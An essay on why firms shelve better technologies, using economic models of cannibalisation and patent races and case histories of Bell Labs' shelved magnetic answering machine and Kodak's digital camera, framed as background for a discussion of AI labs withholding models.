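# Firms that shelved a superior technology, what their rivals did next, and what this suggests about AI labs that withhold their best models

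## Why a firm would shelve a better product

A firm shelves a technology when it has a working version and chooses not to sell it, whatever the reason. In the 1930s Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, built a magnetic recorder and kept it off the market. Kodak later held back the digital camera, and Gillette the stainless steel razor blade. Drug companies have bought rivals' projects and stopped them, and American carmakers agreed among themselves to delay smog controls. More recently, AI developers held back language models in the years before ChatGPT and, in 2026, kept Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra from the general public. In each case, the effect of the decision depended heavily on whether someone else could sell the same thing.

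Firms sometimes practice suppression, which means shelving a technology and also hindering others from developing or using it. Xerox allegedly built up a thicket of patents around its plain-paper copier, then refused to use or license them. *Patent Nonuse and the Role of Public Interest* (Saunders, 2002) reports that the court that heard the complaint found no breach of antitrust law, and that American courts have mostly taken the same view of owners who deliberately leave a patent idle. Collective restraint, in which competing firms agree to hold back, gets closer legal scrutiny than unilateral restraint, in which one firm decides alone. The carmakers had made such an agreement before the Justice Department sued them in 1969.

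Nobody knows how often firms shelve better products. In older studies that Saunders collects, estimates of the share of patents that go unused range from 40 to 90 percent. Most of these patents are probably not valuable technology that firms shelved, since many cover ideas that have no commercial use or that the owner tried and failed to license. Some economists doubted that firms shelved much of value. In a 1983 textbook, Armen Alchian and William Allen called patent suppression "a commonplace of modern folklore". Saunders disagrees and cites cases of suppression, though several of them rest on one side's account of a dispute.

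### The motives that recur

Cannibalisation, in which sales of a firm's new product replace sales of its old one, is the motive economists have studied most. The Romanoff Caviar Company developed a synthetic caviar in response to a Soviet product and could have sold it for a quarter of the price of real caviar. According to Saunders, it apparently never did, because the American caviar market was small and the company did not want to compete with itself. A better product can also shrink a market by making each customer need less. Gisella Clemons, a scientist at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, found a protein that raised the body's uptake of the anaemia drug EPO ten- to fifty-fold. The laboratory offered it to Amgen, which held the main patents on the drug, and Amgen declined. A licensing officer at the laboratory, writing unofficially, attributed the refusal to Amgen's fear of harming a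 lucrative market. The officer worked for the would-be seller, though, and Amgen may have had other reasons.

A firm may also shelve a better product for fear that launching it would reveal the harm done by products it already sells, and expose the firm to liability. In the 1960s, researchers at the tobacco company Liggett & Myers believed they had found a way to remove most of the carcinogens from cigarette smoke. Liggett patented the result but never sold it. James Mold, the company's assistant research director, later said managers thought a safer cigarette would "seriously indict them" for having sold the other kind. He also said someone at Philip Morris, a larger rival, had threatened to "clobber" Liggett if it went ahead. Saunders takes these statements from a complaint in a lawsuit against the industry, so they are allegations. If they are accurate, both Liggett's own fear of liability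 and an industry pact of silence discouraged it from selling the cigarette, and it would be hard to say which was decisive.

A firm may shelve a better product because of the cost of supplying it, even when nobody sees the product as a threat. It can build a working prototype without knowing what the product will cost to make by the million. If factory space or another input is scarce, the firm may also earn more by using it for the products it already sells.

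A firm may also shelve a better product because it doubts that a market exists. It then believes it is giving up nothing, and may be wrong. This motive is the hardest to check afterwards, because doubt is also the most convenient belief for a firm protecting its existing profits. Managers can sincerely doubt the market and still have been slow to look for evidence that it exists.

### What an established seller stands to gain and lose

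Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gave the cannibalisation motive its standard form. It compares what a process that lowers the cost of making each unit is worth to a monopolist and to an inventor who faces a competitive industry. If the monopolist earned a profit of P before the invention and earns P′ after it, its reward for inventing is P′ − P. An inventor with no earlier profit can collect up to the whole of P′.

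A monopolist can gain less from a better process than an outside inventor would by licensing it to a competitive industry. Suppose the number of units sold is 100 minus the price, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist charges 80 to maximize its profit, sells 20 units and earns 400. If a new process cuts the cost to 40, the monopolist charges 70, sells 30 units and earns 900, so the process is worth 500 to it. In a competitive industry with the same demand and costs, the price is 60 and buyers take 40 units. An outside inventor can charge producers a royalty of 20 per unit and earn 800.

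If a bigger improvement cuts the cost to 10, the best price for a sole seller of the new process is 55. That is below the old cost of 60, so the old process drops out. Economists call such an innovation drastic. It is worth 2,025 to the outsider and 1,625 to the monopolist, and the difference is the 400 the monopolist was already earning. An established seller gains less from an innovation than a newcomer does because part of the gain replaces profit it already earns, which the economist Jean Tirole later named the replacement effect. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, describes this as the interest that a firm with substantial profits has in the status quo.

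Arrow's model does not by itself explain why a firm would shelve a better product. In the model, a monopolist gains less from a new process than an outsider would, but it still gains, so it would use the process if it already had it. For a firm to shelve a new product outright, the product must leave it with less profit than the old one did, after the cost of introducing it, as cheap caviar might. New products can also favor the monopolist, as Gilbert (2006) points out in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this literature. A monopolist that sells both the old and the new version can charge eager customers more and reluctant ones less, and may earn more from the pair than a newcomer could from the new product alone.

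Arrow also assumed that only the monopolist could invent. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982 and got nearly the opposite result. They treated the race for a patent as an auction, in which whoever spends most on research wins for certain. In the numerical example, suppose a rival wins the process that cuts the cost to 40. It prices just under 60, takes all the buyers and earns 800, and the old monopolist earns nothing. The monopolist therefore compares 900 with zero instead of with 400, and can outbid a rival for whom the patent is worth only 800. The patent is worth more to the monopolist because a market with one seller yields more total profit than the same market with two. If the innovation is drastic, this advantage disappears, since the rival would then earn as much as the monopolist could.

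A firm that wins a patent race may leave the patent unused, which Gilbert and Newbery called a sleeping patent. Creane and Miyagiwa note in *Forgoing invention to deter entry* that a monopolist can have reason to patent a technology worse than its own, purely to keep it from entrants. An idle patent is therefore poor evidence that a firm shelved something better. It doesn't prove that the firm intended to block rivals either. Stiglitz, Dasgupta and Gilbert showed that competition for patent rights can push firms to invent before the invention is worth using, which leaves some patents unused.

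Gilbert lists the strong conditions that the preemption result needs. The biggest spender must be nearly sure to win, the patent must be airtight, there must be no other way into the market, and the monopolist must have had no competitors at the start. The loser must also be unable to buy the patent from the winner. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, challenged this last condition. He argued that if patents can change hands, entrants who are better at research always win the race, and preemptive patenting does not occur. Shelving would still be possible, because an established firm could buy the winner's patent.

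Jennifer Reinganum's 1983 model drops Gilbert and Newbery's assumption that research spending is certain to produce the discovery. In her model, spending only raises a firm's chance of making it in any given period. Until a rival succeeds, the incumbent keeps earning its old profits, and finding a drastic innovation sooner would only replace them. The challenger has no such profits to lose, so it spends more. In a follow-up, *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1984), Reinganum concluded that the incumbent will patent the innovation "less often than not", and that persistent monopoly is less of a worry than Gilbert and Newbery had implied. Her result is firmest for drastic innovations. Gilbert replies that where the old technology is a close substitute for the new one, the incumbent can, with plausible numbers, invest at more than twice the entrant's rate.

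Both sides have a point, and which one applies depends on how sure the established firm is that it can control the technology. A firm with an airtight patent can shelve a product. Without one, the threat of a rival becomes a reason to launch, and a firm that waits because the rival may never arrive will sometimes be overtaken. Creane and Miyagiwa found an exception, in which the threat of entry is the reason to hold back. In their model, a newcomer can enter only with the monopolist's old technology, for instance once the patent on it runs out. If the monopolist also keeps the old technology, the same cost shocks hit both firms, so the newcomer never has low costs while the monopolist has high ones, and its expected profit falls. The monopolist may then pass up a better technology even if developing it would cost nothing. This happens only when the cost of entry is neither very high nor very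 low, and it remains a theoretical possibility with no documented case.

### A worked example

For a firm that already has the better product, the research money is gone and only the launch is left to decide. Suppose the firm's yearly profit depends on its own choice and on whether a rival brings out something comparable:

| | No rival launches | A rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| The firm shelves | 100 | 40 |
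| The firm launches | 90 | 60 |

If no rival launches, the firm earns 100 by shelving the new product and 90 by launching it, because the new product takes sales from the old one. If a rival does launch, the firm earns 40 by shelving and 60 by launching, because it has a competing product on sale. Suppose a rival launches with probability p, whatever the firm does. Shelving then earns 100 − 60p on average and launching earns 90 − 30p, so shelving earns more only if p is below one third.

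Shelving gains the firm 10 if no rival appears and loses it 20 if one does, so shelving pays only if the odds against a rival are better than two to one. The gain comes from avoiding cannibalisation. The loss depends largely on how readily customers switch, or how contestable the sales are, in Shapiro's term. If loyal customers left the shelving firm with 55 after a rival's launch instead of 40, the loss would be only 5, and shelving would pay at any probability of a rival below two thirds.

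The number of capable rivals also matters. If four firms each have an independent 10 percent chance of launching, p is about 34 percent, just past the threshold, even though no single firm may look dangerous.

Liability affects the decision more than loyalty does. Suppose that whoever sells the new product can expect to lose 20 a year to lawsuits or a damaged reputation. Launching then yields 70 if no rival launches and 40 if one does, while shelving yields 100 or 40. Shelving is therefore more profitable unless a rival is certain to launch, in which case the two choices yield the same. A firm that expects to pay for the harm its product does can hold back without much regard for competitors. If the harm would fall on people who cannot recover the cost from the firm, the firm has no financial reason to count the 20, and only its managers' conscience or an outside rule can make it do so.

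If the probability p that a rival will launch the product is one half, the firm should launch it, unless it can lower p by refusing licences, buying the rival most likely to launch, or persuading all its rivals to wait.

### The questions for each case

Saunders observes that suppression is easier to recognise in hindsight. However, a shelved technology often becomes well known because a rival later launches it, while one that stayed inside a single firm may leave no trace. The known cases therefore probably make shelving look shorter-lived than it is.

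- What did the firm shelve: a finished product, a prototype, or a patent on something it had never tried to make?
- Did it beat what was on sale at the time? A later and much improved descendant proves little about the version the firm actually had.
- Why did the firm hold it back? Papers from the time are better evidence here than memoirs.
- Who else could build it?
- What stood in their way, whether patents, money, secret know-how, an agreement, or their own doubts about the market?
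- How long was the catch-up time, meaning the time from the firm's decision to shelve until another firm sold something comparable?
- How did the firm fare, and did the shelving have much to do with it?

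## Bell Labs and magnetic recording, 1930s to 1950s

Magnetic recording was already public knowledge when Bell Labs began serious work on it in 1930. Oberlin Smith, a machinery manufacturer in New Jersey, published the idea in an American technical journal in 1888, though according to *A Selected History of Magnetic Recording* he never got a model to work. Ten years later Valdemar Poulsen, an assistant to the chief engineer of the Copenhagen telephone company, built one that worked. His telegraphone turned a voice into a varying electric current and fed it to an electromagnet, which left a matching magnetic pattern on a steel wire running past it. When the wire ran past the magnet again, the pattern produced the same current in the magnet's coil, and the listener heard the voice. The 1898 model held a 45-second message on 100 metres of wire, and according to MIT Technology Review's *Making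 Steel Speak* it won a grand prize at the Paris Exhibition of 1900. Poulsen later designed a version that answered the telephone and took a message.

Few people bought a telegraphone. Clark and Nielsen (1995), in *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections*, estimate that the American Telegraphone Company, which made the machine in the United States, sold no more than 170, including those sold after it went bankrupt in 1920. They blame poor management, the inventors' preoccupation with telephone uses, and Denmark's position on the edge of the industrial world. MIT Technology Review puts more weight on the solid steel used for recording, which has poor magnetic properties. Poulsen's American patent dated from 1900 and patents then ran for seventeen years, so by 1930 nobody needed permission to build on his principle.

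### What Clarence Hickman changed

Bell Labs gave a telegraphone to Clarence Hickman, a newly hired engineer, and asked him to work on magnetic recording. The machine's main fault was that its wire had to run very fast, usually at six to ten feet per second. Hickman explained why in *Sound Recording on Magnetic Tape*, published in the Bell System Technical Journal in 1937. The wire twisted as it ran, and to limit the resulting distortion, designers set the two pole pieces, the metal tips that magnetize the wire, some distance apart along its length. This spread the magnetism along the wire, so each instant of sound spoiled the one before it unless the wire moved quickly.

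Hickman replaced the wire with steel tape one or two thousandths of an inch thick and put the pole pieces directly opposite each other on either side of it. The magnetism passed straight through the tape and hardly spread, so each mark was much shorter. At 16 inches per second, Hickman's recorder could capture tones up to 8,000 cycles per second, with each wave taking up two thousandths of an inch of tape. For speech, 8 inches per second was often enough. At the higher speed, half an hour of sound needed about 2,400 feet of tape, which fitted on a nine-inch coil. The telegraphone, at six feet per second, would have needed 10,800 feet of wire.

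In a 1978 letter to his great-niece, made public in *Clarence Hickman #2* (Brady, 1999), Hickman wrote that he had suggested the tape and the opposed pole pieces immediately and that doing so "did not require much brain". He was being modest, but Poulsen's own patent had mentioned steel tape, and engineers in Germany and Britain were working along similar lines.

By the mid-1930s Hickman had built an answering machine around the recorder. It stood about six feet tall in his office, beeped when nobody picked up, and recorded the caller. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, has dated it to early 1934 in one account and early 1935 in another. The earlier date fits better with Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*, which reports that for six months in 1934 callers to Bell Labs heard a recorded greeting and could leave messages. Bell Labs therefore had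 a prototype that had passed a trial on real calls. It was far too big for a home, although Recording History's *AT&T's Response* describes a later version as relatively small and self-contained.

### Why management stopped the work

Mark Clark, a historian of technology, found Hickman's notebook and the company's memoranda in the Bell archives. His 1993 article *Suppressing Innovation* is the main study of the case, and Wu's 2010 book *The Master Switch* brought it to a wide readership. Wu writes in *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, an excerpt from the book, that AT&T ordered Bell Labs to end all research into magnetic storage soon after Hickman demonstrated the machine. Clark concluded that the company also "actively discouraged its development and use by others", which would make this suppression as well as shelving.

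The executives feared that people would telephone less if they thought someone might be recording them. An AT&T executive had written in 1930, four years before the trial at Bell Labs, that a reasonable chance of a recorder at either end of the line would "greatly restrict the use of the telephone". According to the memoranda that Clark found, businessmen might worry that someone could use a recorded conversation to undo a written contract, and callers with something improper to discuss would stay off the line.

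Estimates of how much business was at risk vary widely. The American Telegraphone Company claimed that AT&T feared for up to a third of its calls, but that firm had failed to sell its own recorder and had a motive to blame AT&T. In a second essay on the case, in Communications of the ACM, Wu reports a figure from Clark of about two-thirds of all calls, said to be AT&T's own estimate of how many were obscene, indecent or ethically dubious. Neither figure seems to rest on measurement, but both suggest that the executives thought the potential loss was enormous.

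With stakes that large, even a doubtful forecast could justify shelving the recorder. Suppose that selling recorders would have added 1 percent to AT&T's revenue, an invented figure, and that AT&T would have lost a third of its revenue if the executives were right. Selling would then have reduced revenue on average if they had more than about a 3 percent chance of being right. This motive differs from the replacement effect, because the recorder would have made telephone service less attractive without replacing it. The executives also seem to have given little weight to the revenue from calls that an answering machine would pick up and that would otherwise have gone unanswered.

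AT&T's refusal to sell recorders would keep them off the telephone only if no other firm sold one that customers could connect. Callers worried about being recorded would not care who made the machine, so another firm's recorder would cause AT&T the loss it feared and earn it nothing. By the executives' reasoning, AT&T therefore had an interest in controlling other makers' recorders as well as its own.

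AT&T had the means to do this. Its tariffs, the terms of service that a telephone company files with its regulators, had for decades barred customers from connecting equipment the company did not supply. History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* dates the ban to 1911, and another chapter of the same history gives 1913. Either way, the ban already covered Hickman's machine and other magnetic recorders, though AT&T had not devised it to stop them. The California version applied to any connection made "physically, by induction or otherwise", so a maker could not escape it by using a coil to pick up the ring without touching the wires. The company could remove the device or cut off the customer's service.

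Fear of lost calls was probably not the only reason for the rule. Clark wrote that AT&T's managers believed they could guarantee good service only by controlling everything attached to the network, and that they were suspicious of any innovation that might affect it. This belief would have led them to oppose outside answering machines even without concerns about privacy, so it is hard to say how much each motive contributed.

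AT&T also offered customers a substitute. From 1936, a small business could have its calls forwarded to a switchboard where operators took messages by hand. The telephone company leased the switchboards to private answering services. The service was expensive, but it was reliable, left no recording, and kept the work on AT&T's equipment.

### The recorders that others sold

German engineers were already working on a better tape. Fritz Pfleumer coated paper strips with iron powder, patented the result in 1928 and licensed it to AEG, a large electrical firm. AEG and the chemical company BASF replaced the paper with plastic film, and AEG showed the first Magnetophon recorder at the Berlin Radio Show in August 1935. According to the Computer History Museum's *Audio recorder uses low-cost magnetic tape*, the Magnetophon sounded better than the steel-tape machines and cost much less to run, and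 the 1938 model was the first to succeed commercially. Hickman knew about the Magnetophon, since his 1937 paper cites German articles on it.

Hickman's recorder, which AT&T's managers shelved, was better than the telegraphone, but the Magnetophon's coated tape would have made it obsolete within a few years anyway. Had the research continued, Bell Labs might have moved on to coated tape itself. An American, Joseph O'Neill, had already patented a similar idea in 1927 and done nothing with it. Bell's engineers might not have taken that step, but ending the research made it much less likely.

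The Ipsophon, a Swiss rival to the Bell Labs answering machine, appeared in 1936 and recorded on steel tape. Recording History's *From Switzerland* describes it as a product for large offices and telephone companies, whose users dialled in to hear their messages. Like Hickman's six-foot cabinet, it was not a household product, but it showed that a firm outside AT&T's reach could sell a magnetic answering machine within about two years of the Bell Labs trial.

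Good tape recorders took longer to reach American buyers. John Mullin, a technician in the US Army Signal Corps, brought a Magnetophon home from Germany after the Second World War. He worked on an American version with the singer Bing Crosby and Harold Lindsay, an engineer at the small Californian company Ampex, which introduced its Model 200 in 1948. By then other American firms were selling magnetic wire recorders based on research at the Armour Research Foundation in Chicago.

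The main resistance to tape in American radio came from the two biggest networks, NBC and CBS, which insisted that major programmes go out live. Houlton (1967), in *The Process of Innovation*, argues that recordings threatened them because a recorded show could reach stations by post, without a network. The much weaker American Broadcasting Company (ABC) began repeating its programmes from magnetic tape in April 1948, which let it reach each time zone at the best hour. ABC earned $468,000 that year, while CBS earned about $7.5 million. The firm with the least profit to protect moved first, as the replacement effect would predict.

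### When answering machines reached American telephones

Accounts of when the answering machine reached the United States disagree, partly because they refer to different machines. Some early machines, on sale from the early 1920s, recorded on phonograph discs or cylinders, but AT&T's opposition confined them to the private telephone systems of large firms. Clark and Nielsen date the first magnetic machines offered on the American market to 1953, but a legal record shows that they were offered earlier.

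In 1951 the Doehart Corporation, which distributed the Tele-Magnet answering machine, complained to the California Public Utilities Commission that the local Bell company was threatening to cut off Doehart's customers. The Tele-Magnet played its greeting from a phonograph record and recorded the caller's message on magnetic wire. According to the ruling, *Doehart Corporation vs. Pacific Telephone & Telegraph Company* (1951), Doehart had been distributing the machine for about a year and had sold 38 in the state. Mohawk Business Machines, which made the Tele-Magnet, had complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in July 1949, and an AT&T engineer had begun testing the machine in February 1950.

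Americans could therefore buy a magnetic answering machine by 1950, against the telephone company's rules. By 1951 they could get an approved machine, the Peatrophone, which recorded on discs and which AT&T made available to all its customers after a trial in Ohio. The 1953 date may refer to the first magnetic machine that the Bell companies permitted, which would reconcile the accounts, but it cannot be the date of the first sale.

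The California case also gives some idea of how well these early machines worked. When Doehart's president demonstrated one at the hearing, it failed to rewind the wire properly. The commissioner and the examiner then telephoned two other machines, and both recorded their messages correctly. AT&T's engineer testified that calls from the same exchange usually came through clearly, but many from other exchanges were unintelligible or hard to follow. Poulsen and his partners had struggled with the same problem half a century earlier. The wire also broke several times, and noise in the room could drown out the caller.

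The engineer worked for the company that wanted to keep the machine off its lines, and Doehart called no technical expert to answer him. The engineer's findings are still plausible, because an inductive pickup needs heavy amplification, which adds noise. The regulators found the Tele-Magnet "not practicable" and dismissed the complaint without deciding whether the rule against outside equipment was reasonable. The company did not need to defend the rule as long as it could show that the Tele-Magnet worked badly.

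According to Recording History's *Answering Machines and the U.S. Telephone Companies after 1945*, the FCC, under pressure from inventors and manufacturers, pushed AT&T to relax its policy on long-distance lines. AT&T complied but encouraged its local companies to keep tight limits on which machines customers could use. The FCC mostly sided with AT&T on formal complaints. In November 1951 it issued an initial decision against Mohawk and Jordaphone, another manufacturer. Its final decision, in May 1954, left the question to state and local regulators because, according to the FCC's *Report of the Federal Communications Commission* (1954), people would mainly use the machines for local calls. Manufacturers that wanted a national market then had to win approval state by state.

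By this time regulators had already addressed the fear that troubled AT&T's executives in the 1930s. In 1947 the FCC decided that people could record interstate calls if a device on the line beeped regularly to warn the other party. The rule was easy to break, and the only penalty was the possible loss of telephone service, but it made recording a known part of telephone use. Americans kept making calls, so the executives' forecast was wrong, or at least far too pessimistic.

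### Testing the sixty-year claim

Wu writes that AT&T suppressed and concealed Hickman's research for more than sixty years. That figure is slightly high, since Clark's 1993 article appeared 59 years after the 1934 trial. The notebook and the memoranda did go unread for that long, but historians can take as long to reach papers nobody has hidden. The recording technology was never secret. Hickman had described related work in the company's magazine, the Bell Labs Record, in 1933, and his 1937 paper gave the tape's dimensions, the layout of the pole pieces and the measured results. But the public did not learn that management had blocked a consumer product, or why.

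Bell continued to make some magnetic recorders. Recording History reports that Bell Labs eventually found a small market for its steel-tape machines, though it neglected the technology. The Audio Engineering Society's *Magnetic Recording Equipment* lists a Bell Labs steel-tape recorder alongside the Magnetophon, the Ipsophon and about a dozen early wire recorders. The order to end research was probably less complete or later than Wu suggests, since Hickman published after it is supposed to have taken effect. Clark's narrower claim, that AT&T refused to develop magnetic recording for consumer use, fits the evidence better.

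The catch-up time depends on which product one counts:

| Product | Date | Years after the 1934 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetophon tape recorder, Germany | shown 1935, commercial success 1938 | 1 to 4 |
| Ipsophon answering machine, Switzerland | 1936 | 2 |
| Ampex Model 200 tape recorder, United States | 1948 | 14 |
| Tele-Magnet answering machine, United States, without AT&T's approval | by 1950 | 16 |
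| Peatrophone answering machine, United States, with AT&T's approval | by 1951 | 17 |

AT&T had less influence on magnetic recording than the fourteen-year gap before the Ampex recorder suggests. The war accounts for part of the gap. No AT&T rule prevented American firms from building tape recorders for radio stations or offices, but most did not try. In a separate conference paper, Clark (1993) attributes the slow growth of magnetic recording in the United States to wider social and economic factors. Bell Labs was the laboratory best placed to speed up that growth, so its withdrawal probably delayed the technology somewhat, but AT&T did not control it.

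Wu also writes that Americans did not widely buy answering machines until the 1980s, and he presents this as harm caused by AT&T's decision. But he acknowledges that adoption was just as late in most of the world. European firms had been selling recorders for telephone use since the 1920s, under looser rules than AT&T's, and no mass market appeared. The comparison is imperfect, because a large American market might have made the machines cheaper everywhere. Still, cost and reliability probably explain much of the delay, and the Tele-Magnet's defects suggest that the machines were not ready for ordinary homes in 1950.

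Wu argues more broadly that a monopolist's laboratory "could not originate technologies" that might threaten its owner. Hickman's machine is a poor example, because Bell Labs did originate it and the obstacle came later, in deciding whether to sell it.

### The rule that outlasted the recorder

The restriction on attaching equipment to the telephone lasted much longer than any advantage Bell Labs had in recording. A buyer could use an Ampex recorder without AT&T's help, but an answering machine needed a telephone line, and in most of the country only AT&T could supply one. AT&T did not need a better machine or a patent, because it could enforce its rule against every manufacturer at once by threatening the customer, and regulators gave the rule legal force when they approved AT&T's tariffs.

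Challenging the rule was slow even when the device was trivial. The Hush-A-Phone Corporation sold a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. It filed a complaint in December 1948, and the FCC took seven years to rule against it. A federal appeals court overturned that ruling in 1956, reasoning that a caller could get the same effect with cupped hands. AT&T then allowed attachments that did not endanger its employees, property or service. But according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*, AT&T still decided which devices met that test, and a manufacturer that disagreed had to sue.

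Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sued in 1965. His Carterfone linked mobile radios to the telephone network, so that a worker on an oil rig could call the office or home. He had sold nearly 3,500 by 1966. In 1968 the FCC found the ban on outside equipment unlawful, 34 years after callers had left messages on Hickman's machine and more than half a century after AT&T adopted the rule. The company then insisted on a protective device between its lines and other firms' equipment. As late as 1974 it required one for an answering machine that ran on four batteries.

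AT&T does not seem to have lost much by its decision. It gave up whatever it might have earned from recorders but kept the far larger telephone business. In 1949 the federal government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. The 1956 settlement left the two together but confined AT&T to regulated communications and required it to license its patents to anyone who would pay a reasonable royalty. After that, AT&T could not have built a business in home tape recorders even if its managers had wanted one.

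## Kodak and the digital camera, 1975 to 2012

AT&T could keep other firms' recorders off the telephone because customers depended on its lines. Kodak had no such hold over photographers, who could buy a camera from anyone. It relied on film instead. From 1888, its founder George Eastman sold cameras cheaply and made his profit on the film. He thought every camera "good for at least twenty spools", according to Vinokurova and Kapoor's *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (2025). For some fifty years no competitor matched the quality of Kodak's colour film. A camera that needed no film would threaten the sales that funded the rest of the business.

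The main part for a digital camera was already on the market. In 1969 Bell Labs developed the charge-coupled device, or CCD, a chip that converts light into an electrical signal. Fairchild Semiconductor sold one that divided a picture into 100 rows of 100 pixels. In 1974 a supervisor at Kodak asked Steve Sasson, a young electrical engineer, to find out whether the chip was of any use.

### Sasson's prototype

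Sasson took the lens and exposure mechanism from a Kodak movie camera and fitted the Fairchild chip behind them. Marsh's *How the Digital Camera Transformed Our Concept of History* lists the other parts, including a converter that turned the chip's signal into numbers, a dozen memory chips of 4,096 bits each, a cassette recorder and 16 AA batteries. The camera weighed 3.6 kilograms and was about the size of a toaster. It captured a picture in a twentieth of a second and took 23 seconds to copy it from memory to tape. To see the picture, Sasson put the tape into a separate playback unit connected to a television.

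The camera stored each of its 10,000 pixels as four bits, which allowed sixteen shades from black to white. A picture took up 40,000 bits, and the memory chips held about 49,000, enough for one picture. On 12 December 1975 Sasson photographed Joy Marshall, a technician. Her dark hair came out clearly, but her face was static. In PetaPixel's *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera*, Sasson explains that he had accidentally reversed the order of the four bits. Black was four zeros and white was four ones, so the reversal scrambled only the greys in between. He found the mistake in about an hour and swapped some wires.

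During 1976 Sasson demonstrated the camera to groups of Kodak managers by photographing them and showing the pictures on a television. He told Marketplace (2016) that he expected them to ask how it worked, but they asked why anyone would want to take pictures this way. People were happy with prints, which they could keep in albums and which showed far more detail than a television could. Sasson found the objection to screens odd, because Kodak already did good business in slides that families projected on the wall.

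The managers also asked when an electronic camera would be good enough for consumers. Sasson asked Kodak's research laboratories how many pixels it would take to match 110 film, the worst consumer format he could think of. They said a million, or two million for colour, which was 200 times as many as his camera had. He applied Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles roughly every two years. A 200-fold increase takes between seven and eight doublings, or about 15 years. Sasson told the managers 15 to 20 years, and he now calls the forecast lucky.

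Sasson and his supervisor, Gareth Lloyd, applied for a patent in May 1977 and received it in December 1978. NextShark's *Why the Man Who Invented the Digital Camera in 1975 Was Forced* reports that Kodak barred Sasson from speaking publicly about the camera or showing it to anyone outside the company. The ban can't have kept much from competitors for long, because the patent made the design public and Fairchild would sell them the chip.

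The prototype was not a better product than the film cameras of its day. In 1981 a Kodak executive estimated that most film cameras in use, which cost less than $50, took pictures equivalent to more than two million pixels. Sasson's camera took black-and-white pictures of 10,000 pixels. In TechRadar's *How Kodak invented the digital camera in 1975*, Sasson calls it an "odd-looking collection of digital circuits" that the team was desperate to think of as portable. The fact-checking site Snopes rates the popular story that Kodak hid the invention to protect film as a mixture of truth and falsehood, partly because the camera was not ready to sell.

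Kodak's managers were right about the camera they saw, but they also had a reason to hope it would not improve. In the late 1970s Lloyd asked Douglass Harvey, the head of their division, whether Sasson should continue. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022) reports his answer as "Yes, and I hope you will fail."

It is unclear how far the work then continued. Marsh writes that Kodak shelved the project because of Sasson's forecast and restarted it after Sony showed an electronic camera in 1981. But Kodak had put 22 researchers to work on its own image sensors in 1972, and they produced a working one in 1979. In 1981 Kodak used it in a $110,000 high-speed movie camera for studying machinery. The company may have set aside a consumer camera for a few years, but it kept working on electronic imaging.

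### What Kodak's rivals sold

Sony demonstrated its Mavica in Tokyo in August 1981. The camera stored up to 50 pictures on a small floppy disk as an analogue video signal, in slightly less detail than a television broadcast. Sony expected to charge about $660. Sony took six more years to bring it to market, partly because of cost and picture quality and partly because of efforts to make its disk an industry standard. By then the price in the United States was $4,000, and Sony was selling mainly to newspapers, which could send pictures by telephone without developing film.

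Canon reached the market first, with the RC-701 in July 1986. The camera cost $2,595 alone and nearly $32,000 with Canon's viewer, colour printer and telephone transmitter. A reviewer in Popular Photography compared the prints to pictures on low-quality newsprint.

In 1984 Fuji, Kodak's smaller rival in film, demonstrated a system that put customers' film pictures on a floppy disk for viewing on television. Kodak had shown a similar device in 1982. Vinokurova and Kapoor suggested in their 2022 draft that Kodak's demonstration had discouraged other manufacturers from launching electronic cameras. Their published article instead attributes Sony's delay to price, quality and the disk standard. This is more convincing, because a device for viewing film pictures was unlikely to deter Sony from launching a camera it had already announced.

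Kodak built the first sensor with more than a million pixels in 1986, and a subsidiary sold it in a camera for factories and laboratories. In 1987 Kodak brought out a broad range of equipment for electronic pictures, including players and a telephone transmitter. It had developed a camera to go with the range but never put it on sale.

| Year | Camera | Pixels | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Sasson's prototype, Kodak | 10,000 | not sold |
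| 1981 | Sony Mavica, prototype | 279,300 | about $660 (estimate) |
| 1986 | Canon RC-701 | 380,000 | $2,595 |
| 1986–87 | Megaplus industrial camera, Kodak subsidiary | 1.4 million | $11,500 to $18,000 |
| 1987 | Sony Mavica, US launch | 380,000 | $4,000 |
| 1989 | Sasson and Hills's camera, Kodak | 1.2 million | not sold |
| 1991 | Kodak DCS | 1 million or more | $20,000 to $25,000 |
| 1994 | Apple QuickTake 100, made by Kodak | 307,200 | under $1,000 |

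In 1994, Apple launched the QuickTake 100, the first digital camera that cost less than $1,000. Kodak designed and manufactured it. Apple sold 80,000 in the first year, roughly eight times as many digital cameras as all makers combined had sold before. Casio's QV-10, the first digital camera with a built-in screen, followed in 1995.

After Kodak's managers made their decision in 1976, rivals took ten years to catch up if Canon's analogue camera is comparable to Sasson's prototype. If only a digital consumer camera from a firm other than Kodak or its partner counts, they took 19 years, until Casio's. Both cameras were far better than the prototype. The wait was long mostly because chips took that long to improve, and Kodak did little or nothing to hold Sony and Canon back.

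### The camera of 1989

In 1989 Sasson and a colleague, Robert Hills, built a camera that looked and worked much like a modern digital SLR camera. It had a sensor of about 1.2 million pixels, compressed its pictures and saved them on memory cards. Business Insider's *This man invented the digital camera in 1975*, which draws on a New York Times interview with Sasson, reports that Kodak's marketing department resisted it. The Times wrote that Kodak told Sasson it could sell the camera but wouldn't, because doing so would reduce film sales.

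Accounts of this refusal differ. Snopes applies it to Sasson's earlier prototypes, but those were not ready to sell, so it fits the 1989 camera better. NextShark claims that Kodak permitted the sale and that Sasson decided against it to protect the company's profits. This is hard to believe, because Sasson said that with this camera "the argument was over" and complained that Kodak never embraced it.

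This was a much clearer case of shelving a better product, and the stated motive was to avoid cannibalisation. The camera had about three times as many pixels as Canon's or Sony's. Its resolution was still well below both the equivalent of about ten million pixels that 35-millimetre film recorded and the two million that Sasson had thought necessary for ordinary snapshots. It would also have been expensive. Kodak's DCS, a professional digital SLR built around a Nikon body, cost at least $20,000 when it launched in 1991.

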